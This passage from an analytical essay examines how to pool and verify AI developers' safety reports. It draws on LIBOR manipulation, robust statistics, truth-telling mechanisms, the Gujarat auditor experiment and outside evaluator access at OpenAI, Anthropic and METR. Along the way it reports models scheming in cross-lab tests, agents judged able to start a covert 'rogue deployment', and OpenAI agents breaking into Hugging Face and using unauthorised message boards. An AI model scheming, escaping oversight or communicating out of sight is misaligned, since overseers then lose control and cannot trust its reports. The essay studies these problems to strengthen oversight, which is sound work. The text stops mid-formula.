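During the financial crisis Barclays had another reason to misreport. The association published each bank's submission daily, and a high submission suggested that other banks were afraid to lend to the bank that made it. In September 2007 Bloomberg asked in an article what was wrong at Barclays, whose submissions were the highest in three currencies. Managers then told staff to lower them, and one said the bank should not "stick its head above the parapet". On 29 November the employee responsible for the dollar rate intended to submit 5.50 per cent for one-month loans because he or she had seen an offer at 5.60. After a conference call the bank submitted 5.30, the same rate as another panel member.

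Barclays believed that the other banks were submitting rates that were too low. If so, the whole panel was like the seven developers who all take off three points, and trimming could not have corrected the rate. Trimming may even have made the rate less accurate, because Thomson Reuters discarded the four highest submissions. Between September 2007 and December 2008, Barclays' three-month dollar submission was among those four, or tied with one of them, 89 per cent of the time. If Barclays was right, the calculation often excluded one of the least understated figures.

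An AI developer whose figures appear under its name could feel the same pressure. If it finds that its model misbehaves in 12 per cent of runs while its rivals all report 3 per cent, it can publish its figure and face bad publicity, or choose a test setup that gives a figure nearer 3. The reports would then agree partly because developers were adjusting to one another's figures.

### What investigators could prove

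Barclays paid £59.5 million to the British regulator and $200 million to its American counterpart, the CFTC (2012). The case against it relied heavily on emails, messages and phone calls. Eisl and colleagues doubt that anyone could have made the case from the submissions alone, because banks really did differ in how easily they could borrow, and their rankings changed from day to day. Analysts who pool safety test results have the same difficulty telling differences in test setup from shaded results.

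Criminal cases were less successful. The Serious Fraud Office's *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025), with later updates, records nine convictions of bankers over LIBOR and Euribor. British courts have since overturned eight of them, two in July 2025 and six in October 2026. In the first two cases, the trial judges had told juries that a submission influenced by a trader's interests was automatically not genuine. The Supreme Court held that whether a submission was genuine was a question of fact for the jury, as 5SAH's *Supreme Court Judgment & Central Legal Errors* (2025) explains. The Serious Fraud Office stresses that the court also found ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted.

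The Supreme Court also rejected the idea that a bank had to submit the lowest rate at which it could borrow rather than one selected from a range, according to Mondaq's *UK Supreme Court quashes LIBOR and EURIBOR convictions*. This may be the more useful lesson for AI testing, where a developer can likewise pick the most convenient of several defensible test setups without clearly saying anything false.

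### What replaced LIBOR

The Wheatley Review concluded that LIBOR was too widely used to scrap quickly. It recommended regulating the banks' submissions, backing them with records of actual transactions, and having outsiders audit the banks. It also recommended waiting three months before publishing each bank's submission, so that reporting a high rate would no longer embarrass the bank. It called for the British Bankers' Association to stop publishing rates for which there were too few transactions to check the submissions against.

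This was not enough to save LIBOR. Banks had largely stopped making the kind of loan it was supposed to measure. Daily trading in three-month dollar derivatives based on LIBOR was about 1,000 times larger than the underlying lending, according to Money and Banking's *Eclipsing LIBOR*, so a trader could make a very large profit from a small distortion. Britain's financial regulator phased LIBOR out, and it had fallen out of use by 2024 (LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025)).

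LIBOR's main dollar replacement, SOFR, is based on actual overnight loans secured by US government bonds. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates it as the median interest rate, weighted by loan size. For sterling, the Bank of England publishes SONIA, a trimmed average of interest rates on actual overnight loans. Both replacements still use robust summaries, but they apply them to real transactions rather than to banks' opinions.

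Transactions can be distorted too, if a trader is willing to borrow or lend at a bad price to move a benchmark. Duffie and Dworczak (2021), in *Robust benchmark design*, treat the benchmark as an estimate of a fair price, based on trades by people who may profit from moving it. The administrator chooses how much weight each trade gets, knowing that traders will respond. If every trade counted equally, a trader could split one large trade into ten small ones and gain ten times the influence. Duffie and Dworczak show that if the administrator can't detect or deter splitting, the best unbiased weighted average is the common one that weights each trade by its size, because splitting then gains nothing.

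If a pool counts each report separately, a developer that submits results for five versions of one model gets five votes, so the pool should first combine each developer's results into one. Weighting results by the number of test runs would protect the pool less well than weighting prices by trade size protects a price benchmark. A trader who deals at a distorted price loses money on every unit, but a developer can run flattering tests for very little money. A pool would need to make faking results expensive too. Having developers hand over complete transcripts, which an auditor might check, is probably the nearest equivalent.

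Duffie and Dworczak didn't analyse rules like LIBOR's, which discarded extreme values. Their plain-language account, the World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014), instead suggests including more transactions so that each has less influence, for example by averaging over a longer period. An AI pool can't easily do this, because there are only a few frontier developers. Developers may also find it easier than banks to distort a pool together. *Collusive Benchmark Rates Fixing* (2018) notes that banks can agree on which way to push a rate only if their interests are sufficiently aligned. One bank may gain from a high rate while another gains from a low one. AI developers all benefit when the industry's models look safe, so they could slant their reports in the same direction without discussing it.

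### Contributors that share a source of error

Reports from seven developers aren't fully independent if some of them rely on the same grader, test environment or outside evaluator, such as a testing firm that three of them have used. An error in the shared part affects every result that relies on it.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation between errors, *ρ*, which is zero if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If *n* reports have equally variable errors, with variance *σ*² and the same correlation between every pair, the variance of their average is

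(*σ*²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Independent reports would have a variance of *σ*² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reports:

*n*_eff = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

With seven developers and a correlation of 0.5, *n*_eff is 1.75. With 100 developers it would still be just under 2, because it cannot exceed 1/*ρ*.

Correlations of roughly this size occur among AI graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, making the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the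 time. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when Kohli gave the methods the correct answers.

Using graders from different companies helps only a little. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product labels for online shops with 21 combinations of model and prompt. It found a correlation of 0.53 between graders from the same model family and 0.34 between graders from different families, which made the 21 graders equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten graders were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, and treating all ten as independent could change a statistical test's conclusion. None of these experiments graded dangerous behaviour, where the correlations might differ.

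The breakdown point also offers less protection when reports share errors. The median of seven reports can withstand three bad ones, but if four developers use the same grader and it misses most of the harm, that single fault produces four bad reports, one too many. The row in which A, B, F and G report 3, 2, 3 and 2 per cent could arise this way even if all four developers were honest.

An analyst who knows about the shared grader can combine those four reports first. Their median, 2.5, then counts as one report alongside C's 11, D's 9 and E's 13. The median of these four figures is 10, close to the true average of 11. If the grader had worked properly, the same procedure would have given 11, so combining the reports would not have reduced accuracy in this example. In general, though, the procedure gives less weight to developers that share a grader.

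The analyst has to know which parts of their testing developers share, and can't learn this from the reported rates. Kohli could measure the correlation only because he had the right answers. A pool would have to get right answers by regrading a sample of transcripts. Developers would also have to name their graders, test environments and outside evaluators, including any they unknowingly share, such as two graders built on the same underlying model.

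## The case for making honesty pay

Robust statistics limits the damage from false reports but doesn't give developers a reason to be honest. Another approach is to change the incentives so that even a purely self-interested developer does best by reporting truthfully. Economists call such a scheme incentive compatible. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that AI incident reporting has to be incentive compatible, because otherwise companies may comply only superficially, even with a well-meant mandate.

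### Audits and penalties

Suppose a developer gains *G* by shading a report. A regulator audits the report with probability *p*, and the developer loses *F* if the audit exposes the shading. For a developer that weighs only expected gains and losses, honesty pays when

*pF* ≥ *G*

If shading is worth $5 million and the regulator audits one report in five, the penalty must reach $25 million. If auditors find only half of the shading in the reports they check, it must reach $50 million. More frequent audits allow smaller penalties. If the regulator audited half the reports and auditors found all the shading in them, $10 million would be enough.

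Most fines in current AI laws are far below these amounts.

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it would deter at a 20% audit chance |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | $200,000 |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | $600,000 |
| EU, for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion | €300 million | €60 million |

The 20 per cent figure is high for California, which doesn't require audits. A prosecutor there could seek a larger total by proving several violations, but reaching $25 million would take 25 violations, each fined at the maximum. Fines also do little to stop a developer from choosing a test setup that makes its model look safer, since that may not break any rule.

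The penalty *F* also includes whatever else the developer loses when an audit exposes its misreporting. A company with annual sales of $10 billion would lose $25 million in revenue if a scandal cut sales by 0.25 per cent. People injured by a model might have a stronger case in court if they could show that the developer had hidden the danger. But customers may also punish a developer for honestly reporting a bad result, and avoiding that loss is part of the gain from shading. If reputation were the only penalty and the chance of an audit were 20 per cent, customers would have to react at least five times as strongly to the concealment as to the bad result to deter shading.

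Penalties should cover exaggerating danger as well as understating it, since alarming results can help sell a model. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can promote such results through their system cards and their choice of which evaluators get access.

### Moulin's median

Some rules for combining reports make honesty the best strategy even without audits or fines. The best-known result is in Moulin's *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980), which assumes that each person has a preferred outcome on a scale and likes other outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. Moulin showed that if the group takes the median of the stated preferred outcomes, nobody can gain by misstating their own. He also showed that every efficient rule that has this property and treats people alike takes the median after adding some fixed votes to the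 real ones.

*Truthful Univariate Estimators* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) illustrates this with people choosing the temperature of a shared building. If the group takes the mean, someone who wants 23 degrees can ask for 30 and pull the result up. If the group takes the median and 23 is already above it, asking for 30 changes nothing, and asking for a lower temperature can only move the result further from 23.

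The result doesn't carry over to a pool of safety tests, because a developer usually doesn't want the published figure to be close to its own test result. In the invented pool, developers B to G honestly report 10, 11, 9, 13, 12 and 10 per cent. Whatever A reports, the median will be between 10 and 11, the two middle values of the other six. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (2026) describes this as clipping a report to an interval set by the others. A would report its true rate of 12 and get 11 if it wanted a figure near that rate, but it could report 3 and get 10 if it wanted the lowest figure possible.

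Moulin's theorem still holds in the second case. A has truthfully reported that it prefers a low number, but the pool needed to know what A had measured. If all seven developers preferred zero and reported it, the median would be zero. The median would be more useful for decisions that depend on preferences, such as how many attempts per question a shared test should allow.

Caragiannis and colleagues ask whether the median is also the most accurate truthful way to estimate an average. They assume that sources' values are independent draws from one distribution and that each source wants the estimate to be near its own value. For quantities between 0 and 1, such as rates, the median can be far from the average. If just over half of a large group have a value of 0 and the rest have 1, the average is almost 0.5 but the median is 0, a squared error of about 1/4. Adding well-chosen fixed votes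 to the reports before taking the median reduces the largest expected squared error in a large sample to 1/16, so the typical error in the worst case is 25 percentage points instead of 50. However, developers that all want a low figure would still report low.

### Paying for accuracy

Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2014), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, study sources that don't care about the result but would rather not work hard. A statistician wants accurate data and can't see how much effort each source makes. The proposed payment to source *i* is

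*c*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*₋ᵢ)²

Here *y*ᵢ is the source's figure and *ŷ*₋ᵢ is the estimate of the same quantity based on everyone else's data. The source earns less the further apart they are. The statistician sets *d*ᵢ so that, at the desired level of effort, the cost to the source of a little more work equals the saving in expected deductions. The fixed amount *c*ᵢ is just large enough to make taking part worthwhile. Each source then has one best level of effort, whatever the others do, and the statistician pays no more in total than if it could dictate everyone's effort.

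To get this result, Cai and colleagues assume that each source cares only about its payment minus its effort, that errors are independent and average zero, and that the statistician knows how effort affects each source's accuracy. Sources in the model choose how hard to work, but they can't measure carefully and then report a different result.

Most of these assumptions don't hold for AI developers. Their models also differ, so one developer's result can be far from the others' because its model really is more dangerous. In the honest pool, A's true rate is 12 per cent and the other six average 10.8, so A would earn more by reporting 10.8. If all seven developers subtracted three percentage points from their rates, they would receive the same payments as for honest reports, and their models would look safer. The scheme is better suited to contractors that a pool hires to grade the same transcripts,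 provided they have no stake in the grades.

### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* presents peer prediction, a method that uses one party's report to score another's. At least two parties must judge the same item, but nobody has to know the right answer.

Suppose two companies each review the same transcript and receive $100 if their verdicts match. Each company sees harm in a quarter of transcripts. When one sees harm, there is a 70 per cent chance that the other does too. When one sees no harm, there is a 90 per cent chance that the other agrees. If the second company is honest, the first can expect:

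| What the first company sees | Pay for reporting "harmful" | Pay for reporting "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | $70 | $30 |
| No harm | $10 | $90 |

The truthful report pays better in both rows, and if both companies report truthfully, each earns an average of $85 per transcript. But if both ignore the transcripts and always report "safe", their reports always match and each earns $100, plus whatever it gains from looking safe. More elaborate payments can make truthful reporting pay better even when harm is so rare that one company expects the other to miss it, but the organiser then has to know the probabilities in advance.

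The Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know them. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score for an answer is

log(actual share giving the answer ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares)

An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. The method relies on people treating their own experience as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose a pool asks many engineers whether they have seen an incident that their company didn't report. Those who have seen one expect 40 per cent to answer yes, and those who haven't expect 20 per cent. If each engineer is sure of their own estimate and knows how the other group predicts, they expect these scores:

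| Engineer | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen an unreported incident | 0.42 | −0.17 |
| Has not seen one | −0.14 | 0.06 |

An engineer who has seen an incident thinks that people who haven't will underestimate how common such incidents are, and so expects "yes" to be surprisingly common. Engineers who haven't seen one expect the same of "no", so both groups expect to score higher by telling the truth.

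Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method on people. In one experiment, 133 participants said which of 72 names and terms they recognised, without knowing that 24 of them were invented. In one group, the third with the best truth-serum scores received $25 each, while in the control group a random third did. The group paid by score claimed to recognise fewer invented items than the control group and about as many real ones, even when the experimenters also offered ten cents for every item a participant claimed to recognise. The temptation was small, though, because claiming to know all 24 invented items would have earned only $2.40.

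Weaver and Prelec say that no real data are likely to satisfy all the assumptions behind the method. The method assumes that people are careful statisticians who start from the same beliefs, and that the group is so large that one answer hardly changes the total. They also note that honesty isn't the only stable outcome. If every engineer answered "no" and predicted that everyone would, each would score zero. Honest answers would also average zero, because the full method, which scores the predictions too, is zero-sum, so the engineers would lose nothing on average by covering for their employers.

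Economists have proposed many variants since 2004. Lehmann (2024) reviewed them and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply. But any scheme that compares witnesses needs more than one, and often only the developer can see an incident inside its own systems. Most published test results also come from only one party. Even with several witnesses, AI developers could all report "safe" without secretly agreeing to, because that answer already suits them all.

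### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a more reliable comparison, made with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit since 1996, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but everyone involved thought the system worked badly. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

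The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules in 2009 and 2010:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor, so the plant couldn't look for a lenient one.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, whatever they found.
3. **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges visited without warning to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
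4. **A bonus for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 and the rest 40,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the plants' auditors in advance. For soot and other airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants as over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent. The auditors had put 73 per cent of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while only 19 per cent of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal.

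The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some misreporting remained, as auditors under the new rules still put 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

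Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group's. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1 per cent of readings. The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50 per cent.

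The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't isolate how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose about 0.26 standard deviations above its earlier trend when the bonus began. That suggests the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. The changes also support one another. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor could still win business through a reputation for leniency. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300, but they warn that auditors and back-checkers might start to collude over a longer period.

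Auditors in Gujarat couldn't earn the bonus by agreeing among themselves on low numbers, because the colleges took fresh measurements. An AI pool could likewise pay evaluators based on how closely their results match those of a repeated test. Developers would have to preserve the model version and test setup so that the test could be repeated. A state that requires audits, as Illinois will from 2028, could also assign auditors at random and pay them from a fee on all large developers. The pool could then use the checked cases to correct the unchecked ones. But random assignment would do less to keep evaluators independent of developers than it did in Gujarat, where it covered hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, because there are so few frontier developers and capable evaluators.

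### When penalties discourage reporting or looking

In each year of the experiment, between 26 and 36 per cent of the plants in each group filed no audit, although the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity for not filing. Some of these plants had shut down or said the rules didn't apply to them. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that, under the old rules, especially dirty plants were withholding their audits, which they link to the harsh penalties for extreme pollution. If a regulator punishes bad results more reliably than missing ones, developers with the worst results have reason to stay out of the pool.

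An AI developer can also avoid looking for incidents. Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer $5 million in fines, legal bills and lost sales, and a search of its old records has a 10 per cent chance of finding one. If the developer always reports what it finds, searching adds an expected $500,000 in reporting costs, on top of the cost of the search itself. Raising the penalty for concealment from $25 million to $100 million wouldn't make searching more attractive, because the developer already intends to report anything it finds. A regulator would have to require the search or reduce the cost of reporting an incident.

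Immunity for prompt self-reports would lower the cost of reporting. The state can't waive lost sales, but if $3 million of the $5 million were fines and other costs that it could waive, reporting would cost only $2 million. The expected cost of searching would fall to $200,000, and with a 20 per cent audit chance, a $10 million penalty for concealment would be enough.

Immunity should require reporting by a deadline, or a developer could wait to see whether anyone else noticed the incident. In American aviation, pilots have ten days to report from when they noticed, or should have noticed, a violation. California's deadline runs from discovery, which gives developers more reason not to look for incidents than the aviation rule would. Immunity also shouldn't cover claims by people whom the incident harmed, because covering them would give developers less reason to prevent incidents.

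Gailmard and colleagues propose at first requiring reports only of severe, narrowly defined events and keeping reports of lesser ones voluntary. They argue that broad or vague duties can discourage people from taking part or fill the system with poor data. This would reduce the burden of reporting, but people using the pool would know less about how often minor incidents occur.

Whistleblowers can raise the chance of exposure without more audits. If the chance of an audit is 20 per cent and there is an independent 30 per cent chance that an employee will tell the authorities, the combined chance of exposure is 44 per cent. The penalty needed to deter a $5 million gain then falls from $25 million to about $11.4 million.

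California's whistleblower protection also covers employees who reasonably believe that their company has made misleading statements about its safety framework. LawAI points out that it doesn't cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to probe models for weaknesses. It doesn't cover outside evaluation firms either. Contractors and outside evaluators are among the people most likely to notice that a published test result differs from the one they saw.

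A reward would give employees a stronger reason to report than protection from retaliation does. If the law gave whistleblowers 30 per cent of the fine, an employee in California could receive at most $300,000 for a single violation, which might not make up for losing a career in an industry with few employers. The same share of a $25 million fine would be $7.5 million. Large rewards could tempt an employee to let a problem grow before reporting it, so a law might pay less to those who delay. Rewards also cannot reveal incidents that nobody inside the company has noticed.

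## The case for independent measurement

Outsiders sometimes find incidents that nobody inside a company has noticed, and they usually have less to gain from making its models look safe. Some people therefore think a pool should be based on outsiders' measurements. Developers would still file reports, but an analyst would treat these as leads and count only what an outsider had confirmed. METR wants the whole industry to adopt periodic outside assessments of the risks from companies' internal use of AI.

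Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a developer's reason for supporting independent measurement. Anthropic says it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. It can instead show that material to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions.

If one outside evaluator tests every developer's model with the same setup, the results no longer vary because each developer used a different one, and developers no longer grade their own models. But the evaluator depends on the developers for access, which can also bias its results.

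### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and published the results beside those of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models then powering ChatGPT. Anthropic published its findings on OpenAI's models at the same time, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards to keep them from blocking the tests.

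| Tester | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| OpenAI | Following the operator's instructions when a user's conflict with them | Claude models did slightly better than o3 |
| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Avoiding false statements | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements |
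| OpenAI | Scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |
| Anthropic | Refusing to help with misuse | o3 was the most robust; GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped more often |

The scheming test used 13 scenarios, and the models schemed in fewer than 25 per cent of cases on average, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*

OpenAI warned that the companies were not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because each knew its own models better and had different access to them. It also said that tests designed to be difficult don't show how often models misbehave in real use. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that Anthropic gave a similar caution about its tests, which simulated high-stakes situations instead of ordinary ones.

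For the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI's testers found prompts by probing particular models for weaknesses, then replayed them to other models. Claude may have done well partly because it had different weaknesses. Grading also affected the results. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

Mutual testing can reveal whether two companies favour their own models, if each runs comparable tests on both models. Suppose the true misbehaviour rate is 12 per cent for company A's model and 10 per cent for company B's. Suppose also that B's test setup raises every rate by two percentage points, and that each company understates its own model's rate by three.

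| | A's model, % | B's model, % |
|---|---|---|
| A's results | 9 | 10 |
| B's results | 14 | 9 |

A's results put its own model one point below B's, while B's results put A's model five points above. The average of these two gaps puts A's model two points above B's, which is correct. Each company favoured itself by three points, the difference between its figure and that average. The calculation assumes that the companies favour themselves equally and that a setup affects both models equally. Gringras's experiments give reason to doubt the second assumption, because the same scaffold moved two models' scores in opposite directions.

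The calculation would also fail if each company understated its rival's rate as well as its own. If each took three points off every rate it reported, A would report 9 and 7 per cent, and B would report 11 and 9. Neither company would seem to favour itself, but every figure would be three points too low.

Companies have reasons for such restraint. A company that publishes damaging results about a rival can expect the same in return, and both suffer if legislators conclude that AI in general is unsafe. The 2025 results don't show whether the companies held back. Each published some findings favourable to the other's models, which is mild evidence against strong favouritism. But the companies mostly tested for different things, so an analyst can't do the calculation above with their results. They also tested only released models and did not examine either company's record of incidents.

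### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is closer to a true pool, because one outside body assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same period, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their internal models, including the raw text these models produce while reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how fast they were improving.

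METR combined this with its own tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

In the public report, METR draws one conclusion about the companies together instead of averaging their results. It judged that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. This approach doesn't require the companies' figures to be comparable, but readers learn little from it about individual companies. METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between them.

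Of the 44 incidents behind the report, 26 (59 per cent) came from the developers' public documents or private reports, and the rest came from METR's own tests. An analyst who wanted only independent measurements would have to exclude those 26 until someone outside the companies had confirmed them. One way to follow up would be to give every company's model a task like the one in which the behaviour first appeared.

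METR acknowledges that its relations with the companies affected the work. It noted a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so several details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note. It seldom contested redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but these choices probably made the companies look somewhat better, and readers can't tell by how much.

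### Who controls what outsiders see and publish

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents had behaved. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts and arranged conversations with staff, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators took no payment and published their own report.

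The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited the inquiry to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI defined as the incident. According to OpenAI's later presentation, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and the compromise of its infrastructure continued after 13 July. The investigators also couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation. Their findings are good evidence of what agents did that week, but someone pooling incidents should not treat them as a full account of the breach.

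Anthropic has loosened its terms for METR's reviews over the past year. When METR reviewed part of its August risk report, Anthropic could still veto the review or redact any of it, although it did neither. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

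Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside.

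OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" too. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms are narrower than Anthropic's:

| Evaluator | Scope | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | Agreed with OpenAI; mainly one week of agents' activity | Greenblatt mentions no right to redact | Their own report |
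| METR at Anthropic, from October | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, with broad internal access | Anthropic, in preset categories | METR's own assessments, with no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Four agreed questions about whether models subvert human control | OpenAI may request it for confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports |
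| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | OpenAI's alignment tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more access | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public material | Its own report, but nothing on internal-only models |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, all four evaluators can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

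Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, but objected that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

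OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo said in early December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot in ways that might prevent it from reaching a conclusion.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap for a pool, because a company's most capable models may be internal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but other developers and the public won't. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected Transluce's own conclusions. A pool could require the same of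 every evaluator, so that analysts could distinguish a test that found nothing from one that the developer didn't allow.

### What the public versions left out

Access to internal information has already changed what outside evaluators conclude. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who pooled only companies' public reports would therefore have rated Anthropic's monitoring too highly.

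The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misaligned models low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The public and private versions also differed in how they described the speed of Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied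 a factor of 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but "about two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR then used internal data and interviews to make its own estimate. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though figures near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers advance faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI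 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It may be reasonable to trust METR instead of Anthropic, but readers who accept METR's conclusion are still relying on evidence they can't see.

### Correcting the pool from a random sample

Outsiders don't have to measure everything. They can audit a random sample of reports and use what they find to correct the average of the rest. If there are *m* audits, *y*ⱼ is a developer's reported rate and *a*ⱼ is the audited rate, then

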